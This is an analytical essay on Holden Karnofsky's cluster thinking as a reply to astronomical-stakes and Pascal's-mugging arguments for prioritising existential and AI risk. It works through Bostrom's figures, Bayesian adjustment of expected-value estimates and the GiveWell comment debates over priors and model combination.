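# Cluster thinking as a response to astronomical-stakes and Pascalian arguments for AI risk

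## The argument from astronomical stakes and the two ways of weighing it

To make a decision by cluster thinking, a person checks which option looks best under each of several models of the world and limits how much any uncertain model can affect the result. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, named and defended the method in June 2014 in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. He contrasted it with sequence thinking, which uses a single model. A sequence thinker breaks the question into steps, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever the guesses jointly imply.

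The two methods disagree most sharply over arguments from astronomical stakes. Humanity's future could be so large that even slightly lowering the chance of losing it seems to do more good than any other use of the same money or time. Many people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have relied on this reasoning because they think AI is one of the likelier ways for humanity to lose that future. But the size of the future is a rough estimate, and the effect of any one project on the odds is usually a guess. The two methods disagree about whether the product of these two numbers should decide what we do.

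### From speed to safety

The argument's best-known numbers come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people living good lives, so every year of delay in reaching the stars means losing the lives that the energy could have supported.

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds roughly 10¹³ stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated minds. Each century of delay in colonizing the supercluster therefore loses about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ every second. Bostrom also gives an estimate without simulated minds. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological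 humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should take priority over colonizing space sooner, even though the argument seems to favor haste. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone could realistically affect last for years or decades, so whether we colonize space matters far more than when. Bostrom writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

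That figure follows if the settled future would last a billion years and produce the same value in each. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point then adds one percent of a billion years in expectation, or 10 million years. At the biological estimate of 10²³ lives per century, those 10 million years contain 10²⁸ lives. Bostrom concludes that a standard utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four."

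The conclusion assumes that future lives are worth living, that their value adds up across people, and that distance in time doesn't shrink it too much. Bostrom argues that the last two assumptions can be loosened a good deal. The harder case is person-affecting views, which hold that our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. On these views, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, not because it prevents new ones. In 2003 that meant about 40 years lost for each of six billion people, which would make existential risk a very important concern but not an overriding one. Bostrom adds that if people now alive have even a 1 percent chance of surviving to enjoy the settled universe, the stakes may be astronomical for them too. They would then have more reason to want speed.

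The astronomical-stakes argument holds that the future could contain so much value that even a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs ordinary good works. In Bostrom's title, "astronomical waste" refers to the value lost through delay, but later writers often use it for the value lost if that future never arrives. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry *Astronomical waste* notes this shift in meaning and offers "astronomical stakes" as a term for the second kind of loss.

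### The argument as a product

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a project that aims to reduce existential risk, nearly all of that sum comes from one term:

expected value ≈ (increase in the probability of survival) × (value of the future)

A project that raises the chance of a modest future of 10 billion lives by one in a million is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. That is ten times the value of a health program that would certainly save 1,000 lives with the same budget. At this scale, though, the comparison depends heavily on the guess about the project's effect. If the true effect is one in 100 million, the project is worth only 100 lives and the health program is better.

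Bostrom's biological count, 10²³ lives per century for a billion years, gives a total of 10³⁰ lives. With that figure, the health program has the higher expected value only if the project raises the chance of survival by less than one part in 10²⁷. No investigation of the project could establish or rule out an effect that small, so the size of the future decides the comparison before anyone has examined whether the project works.

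### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) isolates this feature with a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this arrow notation for very large numbers, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers tall, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

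Disbelieving the stranger isn't enough to defeat the threat. Yudkowsky considers a reasoner who follows Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor under which a hypothesis that takes *K* bits to describe gets a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴷ. The stranger's magic powers take many bits to describe, so the probability starts out minute, but even a vast number of victims can be described in very few. Adding an arrow to that number in up-arrow notation therefore barely lowers the probability, while the stakes grow enormously. Yudkowsky, who had no satisfactory solution, posed this as a problem about AI. A person would laugh the stranger off, whereas a program built strictly on this rule would let such threats override everything else in its calculations.

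Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with numbers small enough to check. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay it many times over. Pascal reasonably replies that the larger the promised sum, the less he believes in it, since the man probably doesn't have 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims magic powers to deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸. The expected return is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸, or 100 days, for a net gain of 99. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. Every quantity in the story is finite, so Pascal can't blame the paradoxes of infinity, as critics of his original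 wager on God have done.

Pascalian arguments rely on fanaticism, the view that an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough good is better than any sure good. Wilkinson (2020) defines it precisely in *In defense of fanaticism*. Fanaticism says that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance ε of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. Anyone who maximizes expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to agree, because any *V* greater than *v*/ε will do. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, describes the same idea in terms of losses. Fanaticism tells you to accept any finite loss for a tiny probability of gain, provided the gain is large enough.

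Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives have worse implications, and he illustrates it with a charitable donation. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Its expected value is higher than that of the bednets even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and the same would be true for a large enough finite number of lives.

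The astronomical-stakes argument resembles Pascal's mugging: both multiply a small probability by a vast payoff, and in both the payoff can be so large that no plausible correction to the probability changes the verdict. But the mugger can name any number and raise it when Pascal hesitates, while Bostrom bases his number on a count of stars and estimates of what each could support, so he can't raise it just because a donor is unconvinced.

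The probabilities may also differ. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging*, the case for work on existential risk resembles the case for voting, which nobody regards as a mugging, and people misapply the term when they use it for any high-stakes case, regardless of its probability. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a thousand researchers together cut a risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, each one's average share of the reduction is one in 100,000. That is much larger than one in 10 quadrillion, and acting on it doesn't require fanaticism.

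I think that reply succeeds against the charge of fanaticism, but the 10 percent, the 9 percent and the thousand researchers would all be guesses in any real version of the case. Cluster thinking addresses this weakness, since a probability can be large enough to take seriously even when there is almost no evidence for it.

### Two ways to compare two charities

A sequence thinker argues in the form "A, and B, and C; therefore X." Karnofsky's example is Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. Hanson lists ten propositions and gives each a probability of 50 to 80 percent. Multiplying these gives a 0.1 to 11 percent chance that all ten are true, which one can use to decide whether cryonics is worth the price. But if one of the ten should have had a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson missed an equally unlikely eleventh condition, the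 result is too high by orders of magnitude.

A cluster thinker treats such a chain as one perspective among several. Others include outside views, which rely on track records, expert opinion or similar cases rather than a causal story about the case at hand. Each perspective's weight depends on its robustness, meaning how likely its conclusion is to stay the same if someone improved the model or learned more. Karnofsky says that highly uncertain perspectives are "sandboxed," which in effect caps their weight however large the magnitude they imply. In his example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

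He then applies both styles to a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus. Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that humanity eventually colonizes space.

The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for each. For A, the estimate comes down by 50 percent because costs may be higher and the evidence weaker than they look, and by another 50 percent for doubts about the organization's competence. A quarter of it remains. B gets much rougher treatment:

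- 95 percent off because the calculation is so speculative
- 75 percent off for doubts about the organization
- 80 percent off because experts seem to prefer A
- 95 percent off because charities like A have a better track record

What survives is 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.05, or one part in 8,000. In Karnofsky's example B still wins.

He leaves the raw estimates as letters, but an example with numbers shows how this happens. A keeps a quarter of its raw estimate and B keeps 1/8,000, so B comes out ahead whenever its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times A's. Suppose $1 million given to A would save 400 lives before the discounts and 100 after them. Suppose the same sum given to B raises the odds of colonization by one in a billion, and colonization is worth 10¹⁶ lives. B starts with 10 million expected lives and ends with 1,250. If colonization is worth 10³⁰ lives, B ends with about 10¹⁷, and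 a skeptic would have to find twelve more reasons for a 95 percent discount before A pulled ahead. People tend to choose discounts from a familiar range, and a 95 percent discount removes little more than one zero, while the number of future lives in this calculation has thirty.

The cluster thinker looks at the same considerations. A's cost per life saved is strikingly good and the estimate probably isn't badly wrong, so it counts strongly for A. B's estimated cost-effectiveness is higher even after the adjustments, but it is so uncertain that it counts only weakly for B. A also seems to be the better organization, experts seem to favor it, and charities of its kind have done better in the past. The cluster thinker has a fair amount of confidence in each of those signals and chooses A.

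Sequence thinkers and cluster thinkers both calculate expected values, but they use the results differently. Sequence thinkers let the result determine the decision, while cluster thinkers treat it as one consideration among several and weight it by how robust it is. When a calculation is robust enough, as in some engineering problems, it outweighs all the other considerations and the two styles agree.

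Cluster thinking also doesn't treat uncertain probabilities as low ones. A cluster thinker can pick A without concluding that space colonization is unlikely or would be worth little. And a tiny probability can be robust. The chance of winning a well-run lottery is minute, but nobody expects to revise it, so the cap has little effect.

Karnofsky calls both styles approximations to an ideal way of combining beliefs, which he tried to formalize on a separate page, and he doesn't claim that cluster thinking is the correct theory of rational choice. He also thinks the world has a greater shortage of sequence thinking than of cluster thinking, because people who follow a chain of reasoning wherever it leads reach ideas that deference to conventional wisdom would have ruled out. He uses sequence thinking to generate and discuss ideas and cluster thinking to make most final choices. He claims no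 originality and names several forerunners: Philip Tetlock on foxes and hedgehogs, Luke Muehlhauser on combining and adjusting models, Jonah Sinick on many weak arguments against one strong one, Nick Beckstead on common sense as a prior, Brian Tomasik on cost-effectiveness under uncertainty, and Paul Christiano on brittle arguments.

Defenders of an argument under the cap can still increase its influence by making it more robust, either by grounding a guess in better evidence or by showing that unrelated lines of reasoning reach the same conclusion. Enlarging the payoff does not increase its influence. Karnofsky gives the example of the simple argument that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones. He says he took it more seriously after learning that skeptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were still impressive, and that aid agencies had been behind the eradication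 of smallpox.

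## How an uncertain estimate loses its influence

Karnofsky first argued for such a limit three years before he named cluster thinking, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). His argument relies on Bayesian adjustment, which moves an estimate toward what one expected beforehand, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is. His example is BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by user reviews. It treated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average, then 3.66 stars. With this rule, three five-star reviews produce a rating of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars produce 4.70.

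Charities don't have reviews to count, so Karnofsky uses the spread of possible errors instead. He asked Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to derive the formula. If the prior expectation and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

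### A claim that shrinks as it grows

Let 0 stand for the value of an average action, and let the prior have a standard deviation of 1. Someone now estimates that an action is worth X, but so roughly that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky represents this with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The formula then gives

adjusted value = (0 + X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

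The formula turns an estimate of 1 into 0.5, 10 into about 0.1, and 1,000 into about 0.001. Above 1, the larger the estimate, the less it counts. Under ordinary discounting, someone who sees a 99.99 percent chance that an estimate of one million is worthless still values the action at 100, while the formula gives one millionth. Karnofsky welcomes the formula's steeper discount for larger claims, since he would worry less about a stranger who threatened 100 people than about one who threatened a single person.

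GiveWell's November 2011 follow-up, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, adds more estimates. If several independent, equally rough estimates agree on X, their combined error is smaller, so the adjusted value can be higher. One estimate can't raise it above 0.5, but 100 can raise it to 5. Karnofsky warns that separate calculations for the same charity tend to share data and assumptions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of estimates can't raise the adjusted value above about 0.7. He therefore recommends checking a charity's story from unrelated angles over repeating the calculation.

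All of this depends on how fast the error grows with the claim. A generalization that goes beyond GiveWell's posts shows how much. If the error has a standard deviation of X^k, then

adjusted value = X / (X^(2k) + 1)

For large X, this falls only if k is greater than 1/2. At exactly 1/2 it levels off at 1, and below 1/2 it grows without limit, so a large enough claim would still outweigh other considerations.

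The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the follow-up, doubted that the error should grow as fast as X and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. Halving the error only raises the peak from 0.5 to 1, and the decline still follows. The square root is the borderline case, where the decline disappears. Karnofsky replied that for a back-of-the-envelope estimate, the chance that the action is no better than average shouldn't depend on how big the estimate is. Only an error proportional to X keeps that chance fixed, at about 16 percent in his model. With a square-root error, an estimate of 100 would be ten standard deviations above average, so naming a large number would almost prove that the action was good. I find this reply convincing when the number is one a mugger has made up.

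### How extreme the prior has to be

GiveWell also posted the 2011 article on the forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky objected to one of its charts. The chart showed a prior centered on 0 and an estimate centered on 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted value was 5, which is five standard deviations from both. Yudkowsky thought that the prior and the evidence couldn't both be right, and that a careful reasoner would stop and look for the mistake instead of averaging the two.

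Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) developed this into the main reply to Karnofsky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, funded the paper. Kaas points out that Karnofsky's prior makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10⁻²² times as likely as the mean itself. In his view, Karnofsky's conclusion depends almost entirely on this prior, which practically rules out extraordinary charities before anyone looks at one.

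In an example from Kaas, a charity's return is 0 with probability 0.4999, 1 with probability 0.5, and 100 with probability 0.0001. An analysis that is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random, gives 100. That result is four times as likely if the return really is 100 than if it is 0 or 1, yet the return of 1 still contributes more than twelve times as much to the expected value as the return of 100. If the extreme return were 10,000 with the same prior probability, it would contribute eight times as much as the return of 1. The prior probability therefore has to keep falling as the claimed return grows, or large enough claims will dominate the expected value.

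Kaas argues that, for existential risk, confidence in an estimate would have to fall very far before the estimate lost its influence. He cites an estimate from a talk by Anna Salamon that research on AI risk saves about eight people now alive per dollar, while international aid saves one life per roughly $1,000. If Salamon's estimate is either right or worthless, aid saves more lives per dollar only if the chance that the estimate is right is below about one in 10,000. Including future generations makes that threshold far lower. Kaas concedes that Salamon's figure may be too high by a few orders of magnitude.

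Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, had already argued in comments on GiveWell's follow-up that history contradicts a normal prior. Vaccinating children in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, only about one charity in tens of thousands would be more than four standard deviations above the mean, and one in hundreds of billions more than seven. Anyone who held such a prior couldn't believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination did far more good than typical charity.

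Shulman also pointed out a stranger consequence, which he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument." If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a lasting civilization, then some projects, such as the search for asteroids on course for Earth, have done an immense amount of good. The prior implies that almost certainly no project does that much good. It follows that humanity is almost certainly headed for early extinction or a cramped future, which nobody should be able to learn just by thinking about charities.

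Karnofsky answered that a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, was quite defensible and would support the same analysis. Shulman thought this prior would reduce the problem but not remove it. Karnofsky also proposed a more general test. He expected his conclusions to hold if the prior probability of doing at least X good falls faster than X rises. Otherwise, muggers can win by naming larger numbers.

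Kaas accepts the test but denies that passing it settles the matter. He uses a Pareto distribution, a power law with a much thicker tail than a bell curve. The essay *on priors*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, also names the Pareto and the log-normal as the two most reasonable distributions for such a prior. In Kaas's version, every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and the chance of saving at least X is inversely proportional to X to the power of 1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The larger claim is 100 times as big and 1,000 times less likely, so its supporters need evidence only ten times as strong to give it equal expected value. Kaas thinks good reasoning can supply that evidence, since most of the million charities are obviously not contenders.

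But his numbers are small by Bostrom's standards. Under the same prior, the evidence needed grows with the square root of the claimed impact. A project said to save 10³⁰ lives per million dollars would need evidence about 30 trillion times as strong as the aid charity's. So even a prior with a thicker tail than a bell curve can heavily penalize astronomical claims.

Yudkowsky, commenting on Kaas's post, argued that evidence can overcome even a far harsher penalty. He considered Robin Hanson's suggestion that, because few people can ever decide the fate of N others, the prior probability of being in that position should be inversely proportional to N. For 10⁵⁰ future lives the prior is 10⁻⁵⁰, and overcoming it takes 166 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Another commenter thought that 166 independent bits was a lot to ask of a novel argument, and Yudkowsky admitted that he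 shouldn't have written "just" 166. But he maintained that a skeptic who dismisses strong evidence because people are too often overconfident to justify such extreme probabilities must apply the same caution to the prior of 10⁻⁵⁰.

Kaas makes a similar point with the example of running into an acquaintance in a foreign country. The odds against it may be billions to one, yet a good look at the person is enough to establish who it is. The comparison is limited because people have recognized faces many thousands of times and know how rarely they get one wrong, while nobody has that kind of record with arguments about the distant future.

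### Merit relative to other actions

In his reply under Kaas's post, Karnofsky said he had never assigned an extremely low probability to any particular event. His prior was about how good an action is relative to other possible actions, not about how many lives it saves. Suppose action A has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and action B has a 50 percent chance of saving one. In expected lives saved, A is about 10²⁰ times better. That ratio could be wrong because A's chance of success is lower than it looks or because B does more good than the calculation includes.

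Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, had suggested this reading in the same discussion, and it weakens Shulman's argument considerably. If ordinary good works have flow-through effects (indirect and long-run consequences), a vast future makes them more valuable too, so a prior that no action is far more valuable than the rest no longer implies that humanity is doomed. Beckstead added that the prior should apply to the benefits people could have expected from an action at the time. A few successes on the scale of the smallpox campaign therefore don't refute it, just as a few stocks that rose sharply don't show that anyone could have known they were underpriced.

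Karnofsky also denied that assigning a low probability expresses great confidence. If someone offers to pick a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, at least one number must have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. Yet if that number is announced, a listener will believe it at once. This answers the objection that people with very small priors can't be persuaded by evidence. It doesn't show that existential-risk projects are about as good as the alternatives, and Karnofsky agreed with Kaas that Bayesian adjustment alone doesn't rule out those projects.

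### Weighting several models

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) replaces the single estimate and prior with any number of models. He presents this approach as a way to clarify his thinking and says it might be badly flawed. He starts with two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a little-known company goes public, and the investor guesses that the chance of this is 50 percent. Both bets have an expected value of $50, but learning more could change the second estimate a great deal.

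For each model *i*, Karnofsky writes *e* for the expected value it currently gives and *u* for the standard deviation of the value it might give if someone improved it. When the errors are normal and uncorrelated,

combined estimate = (e₁/u₁² + … + eₙ/uₙ²) / (1/u₁² + … + 1/uₙ²)

Suppose the investor's poor track record suggests a loss of $10 on either bet, give or take $20. If the coin calculation is accurate to within $1, the combined estimate is a gain of almost $50, and the investor should take the bet. If the company calculation is accurate only to within $100, the combined estimate is a loss of about $8, and the investor should decline. These figures are invented, but Karnofsky describes the same reversal in words.

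He then applies the method to a charity whose donors might save 10⁵⁰ lives. Many people hesitate to give any disputed claim a probability below one in a million, because such a low number seems overconfident. But multiplying 10⁵⁰ by one in a million gives 10⁴⁴ expected lives, so people who choose that probability out of modesty end up nearly certain that the charity is the best in the world. They also can't apply this minimum consistently, because at most a million mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of one in a million.

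In Karnofsky's framework, the donor admits that the corrected figure could lie almost anywhere between roughly zero and 10⁴⁹ lives, with about equal probability for each order of magnitude. A distribution that flat contains hardly any information, so when the donor combines it with a model of what donations usually achieve, the result stays close to the usual figure.

The same reasoning lets the mugger's victim refuse without assigning the threat an infinitesimal prior. The victim needs only a mildly informative model, such as "giving money to strangers is often a bad idea," and an estimate of the mugger's honesty so uncertain that it is nearly flat. Karnofsky wants to be someone who would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, and still refuse the mugger. An upper limit on the value of lives wouldn't produce that combination, because it doesn't distinguish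 reliable probabilities from unreliable ones.

Karnofsky adjusts the final expected value and leaves the probabilities inside each model unchanged, but GiveWell later made skeptical adjustments to key inputs, such as the measured effect of vitamin A supplements. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes these adjustments as GiveWell's main protection against overestimating the programs that look best.

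### When two models flatly disagree

Beckstead tested the formula, in the comments on GiveWell's June 2014 essay, with two models of one action. One gives a value of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and the other gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The combined estimate is

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089

Beckstead thought the higher figure should dominate, because the value is almost certainly far above 1,000 under the second model. He asked why Karnofsky didn't give each model a probability of being right and average the values using those probabilities. With equal probabilities, this gives 5,500. It gives 1,089 only if the first model has a 99 percent chance of being right.

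Karnofsky defended the figure of 1,089. He said that the first model's estimate is much more precise, and that the result looks odd only because the two distributions barely overlap. He added that Beckstead's average is suited to rival hypotheses of which exactly one is true, whereas his own models are overlapping ways of looking at the same question.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, criticized both approaches. No model is entirely accurate, so it can't be right to assume that exactly one is, and models that share assumptions don't supply independent information. When two models are equally confident and radically different, he argued, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the truth is unlikely to lie in between. The numbers in Beckstead's case support his argument. The combined figure of 1,089 is about nine standard deviations from the first model's estimate and 89 from the second's,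 so it is nearly impossible under either model. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about the 2011 chart. The sensible response is to find out which model is badly wrong, but the formula has no step for doing so.

Another commenter, Colin Rust, gave a version of the formula for models with correlated errors. Karnofsky agreed that assuming independence exaggerates how much robustness each extra model adds.

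### Medians and means

Cotton-Barratt's other main objection concerned Karnofsky (2014), *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*. In the example, Alice considers investing $1,000 in a friend's plan for a smartphone operating system. She guesses a one-in-10,000 chance of a $20 billion company, which makes her stake worth $20,000, though the right figure could easily be $20 or $20 million. The record of similar investors suggests $1,454 (model 2), and the opinions of two friends suggest $500 (model 3).

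Karnofsky's collaborator Jacob Steinhardt combined the three by taking the geometric mean of their probability densities. Karnofsky then reported medians as if they were expected values. In distributions with long tails the two can be very far apart, because a few enormous outcomes raise the mean and leave the median alone. After Cotton-Barratt complained, Karnofsky added a note to the framework and posted both sets of figures in the comments on GiveWell's essay:

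| Case | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 alone (Alice's guess) | $22,545 | $156 billion |
| Model 2 alone (similar investors) | $1,456 | $2,463 |
| Model 3 alone (friends' opinions) | $512 | $2,495 |
| All three combined | $961 | $5,289 |
| Combined, model 1 far more optimistic and uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| Combined, model 1 more robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Cotton-Barratt misread these figures as showing that making model 1 wildly optimistic and uncertain had lowered the median but more than doubled the mean, which would have been a serious problem for Karnofsky. Karnofsky had labeled the last two cases only as alternatives and listed them in the opposite order from the worked example. The worked example gives $896 as the median for the wildly uncertain case, so the corresponding mean is $5,310, less than half a percent above the original. The doubled mean belongs to the robust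 case. Both the median and the mean therefore changed substantially only in the robust case, as Karnofsky said.

What Alice should do still depends on whether she uses the median or the mean. Her $1,000 stake is worth $961 by the median, a small loss, but more than $5,000 by the mean. The combined mean is also more than twice the mean of either cautious model. This is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's warning that taking a geometric mean with a nearly flat distribution can thicken the tail. Multiplying the densities would avoid the thicker tail, but it treats the models as independent and counts any shared information more than once.

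The wildly uncertain model had so little effect on the mean partly because Steinhardt gave the two cautious models tails in which the chance of exceeding X falls as 1/X². If it fell as 1/X^1.2, both models would still pass Karnofsky's test. But combining them in the same way with a nearly flat model 1 would make the mean grow about tenfold for every five orders of magnitude that model 1 covered, so an uncertain enough guess would again dominate Alice's decision.

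## Whether the limit is ad hoc, blind to scale or biased toward the status quo

### A universe 10²² times larger

Under the cap, a shaky argument gets no extra weight when the stakes it describes are larger, which can look like blindness to scale. Robert Wiblin illustrated this with a thought experiment in a comment on GiveWell's essay. Suppose everyone believes that the solar system is all there is. Charity A works toward space colonization, and charity B helps people without affecting colonization. The solar system is huge, so A scores five out of five for potential impact, but the cluster thinker still prefers B after weighing everything else. Then astronomers discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. Space is 10²² times larger than anyone thought, but A already had the maximum score, so B wins by about the same margin as before.

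Karnofsky replied that this needn't be a mistake, and that an ideal reasoner who maximizes expected value could react the same way. Whether he is right depends on what the cluster thinker knew about A. If nobody had any idea whether A's work affects colonization, the discovery multiplies a number that was little more than a guess. But if solid evidence showed that A raises the odds of colonization by a known amount, the discovery should change the decision, and a five-point scale is flawed if it prevents that.

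Nick Beckstead raised two similar cases in the same discussion. In the first, an employee can imagine a way that doing a task at work would cause a nuclear meltdown, but refusing would be weird, rude and against company policy. Beckstead wanted a method that lets the one uncertain but important argument outweigh the others. In the second, an opera charity is transparent, has excellent staff and has plenty of room for more money, while a vaccination charity is only average on those points. He worried that cluster thinking would rate the opera charity too highly.

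Karnofsky answered that an argument's certainty sets only an upper limit on its weight. Extraordinarily uncertain arguments can matter only a little. Moderately certain ones can matter a lot if they concern something very important, and highly certain ones can matter overwhelmingly.

This rule handles the opera charity, because it is highly certain that saving children's lives matters more than staging operas. It also handles the meltdown if the employee can point to a plausible mechanism, but it gives little weight to a vague fear. Karnofsky separately endorses taking precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of. In Wiblin's case, the rule gives the right answer when the evidence about charity A is good, and otherwise leaves the choice unchanged.

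Wiblin also conjectured that cluster thinking improves the median outcome at the expense of the average. No single mistake can ruin a decision, but the method fails badly when one insight matters far more than everything else. As a made-up example, suppose a donor meets 100 speculative arguments, each with a 1 percent chance of being right. An ordinary donation does one unit of good, and acting on a correct argument does 1,000. A donor who ignores all the arguments and makes 100 ordinary donations does 100 units of good, while a donor who follows them all does 1,000 on average. But if each argument's true chance of being right is one in 10,000, following them all does only 10 units on average.

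Karnofsky rejected the conjecture. He thought sequence thinking leads to plainly irrational choices, not just to gambles that usually fail. The disagreement is largely about whether people's estimates of small chances are accurate on average, and nobody has a record against which to check estimates about the far future.

Carl Shulman suggested that gaps of many orders of magnitude between causes often come from uneven accounting. An analyst might count effects on future generations for one cause but not for another, or compare political campaigns for one with direct aid for the other. Shulman argued that if the analyst made the best case for each cause, the top candidates wouldn't be ten orders of magnitude apart. Karnofsky agreed that the estimates would move closer together, but he thought guesses about things such as the long-run effects of bednets would still vary enough to swamp other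 important factors.

### Regression to normality

Karnofsky often combines the cap with what he calls regression to normality, which means requiring more robust support for arguments with stranger practical implications before he takes them seriously. One way to do this is to weigh "what seems normal is good" as one more model alongside the rest. The cap doesn't require regression to normality, since someone could limit the influence of uncertain arguments without favoring convention.

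Karnofsky defends the limit with the example of a drunk man who knows his judgment is impaired and works out that jumping from a height has a high expected value. The man could discount the conclusion because he is drunk, but he would be choosing the discount with the same impaired judgment. A fixed limit on the weight of uncertain arguments protects him whatever the argument is. Karnofsky admits that the comparison fits less well the more rational a person is, though he thinks people easily overrate their own rationality.

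The example supports limiting the influence of reasoning that one has grounds to distrust, but it doesn't show that normal behavior is safe. A drunk man who smells smoke at night shouldn't go back to sleep just because people normally sleep at night.

Karnofsky also argues that errors in a long chain of reasoning, such as a missing condition in the case for cryonics, tend to favor unusual actions, so correcting them usually leads back toward normal behavior. This is true of plans that can succeed in only one way. But an analyst can also overlook other ways for a plan to succeed or for a danger to arise, which makes the unusual action look worse than it is.

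Forecasters provide better evidence because they have track records. Karnofsky quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver, who writes that group forecasts tend to be more accurate than individual ones and that he worries when his own differ radically from his competitors'. Karnofsky adds that if one model in a combined system disagreed with the others by a factor of 10¹⁰, it would probably contain a coding error. But election forecasters can learn which models to trust from regular results, and people forecasting the next million years don't get that kind of feedback.

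Combining models doesn't always favor the familiar, either. In a reply to Luke Muehlhauser, Karnofsky gave the example of someone who usually likes Thai food but has just taken miraculin, a substance that changes how food tastes. If that person is confident about what miraculin does, that can outweigh a long record of enjoying Thai food.

Another defense compares unfamiliar subjects to the stock market. An amateur trader should assume that his ideas about stocks are worth nothing, however good they seem, because many skilled people are already looking for the same bargains. Karnofsky thinks people should be just as modest about any subject they know little about. But he also says that a market is only as efficient as the effort people put into it. Traders get rich by correcting prices, while people in the distant future can't pay anyone to help them, so there is less reason to assume that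 others have already found the best ways to help them.

Karnofsky expects most of the effects of a donation to come from factors the donor never considered. He thinks expert opinion and ordinary morality often predict those effects well, because breaking moral rules for distant benefits tends to backfire in unexpected ways. Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this evidence comes from local effects, and that Karnofsky gives no reason to expect the same rules to work over the very long run.

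Karnofsky concedes that regression to normality can encourage people to conform to terrible beliefs. He blames some historical violence on people who let one overriding concern, such as Marxist theory, justify obvious harm. He wants a more robust case for the ends when the means are worse. But slavery was once normal, so a rule that favors normal behavior would have protected it.

He also thinks that most people regress to normality far too much, even if effective altruists do it too little. He had done it too much himself when he at first resisted the case for aiding poor countries rather than rich ones, the case for freer movement of workers, and the views of people focused on the long-term future about which global catastrophes are most worrying. By 2014 he regarded all three as extremely important and said he had underestimated how much research lay behind them.

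His remedy is to make limited bets on new ideas, even ones that are probably flawed. A bet should help people test and improve the idea without getting in the way of more promising ones. He describes the founding of GiveWell as such a bet. This policy funds unconventional ideas, but with less money than their supporters calculate they should get.

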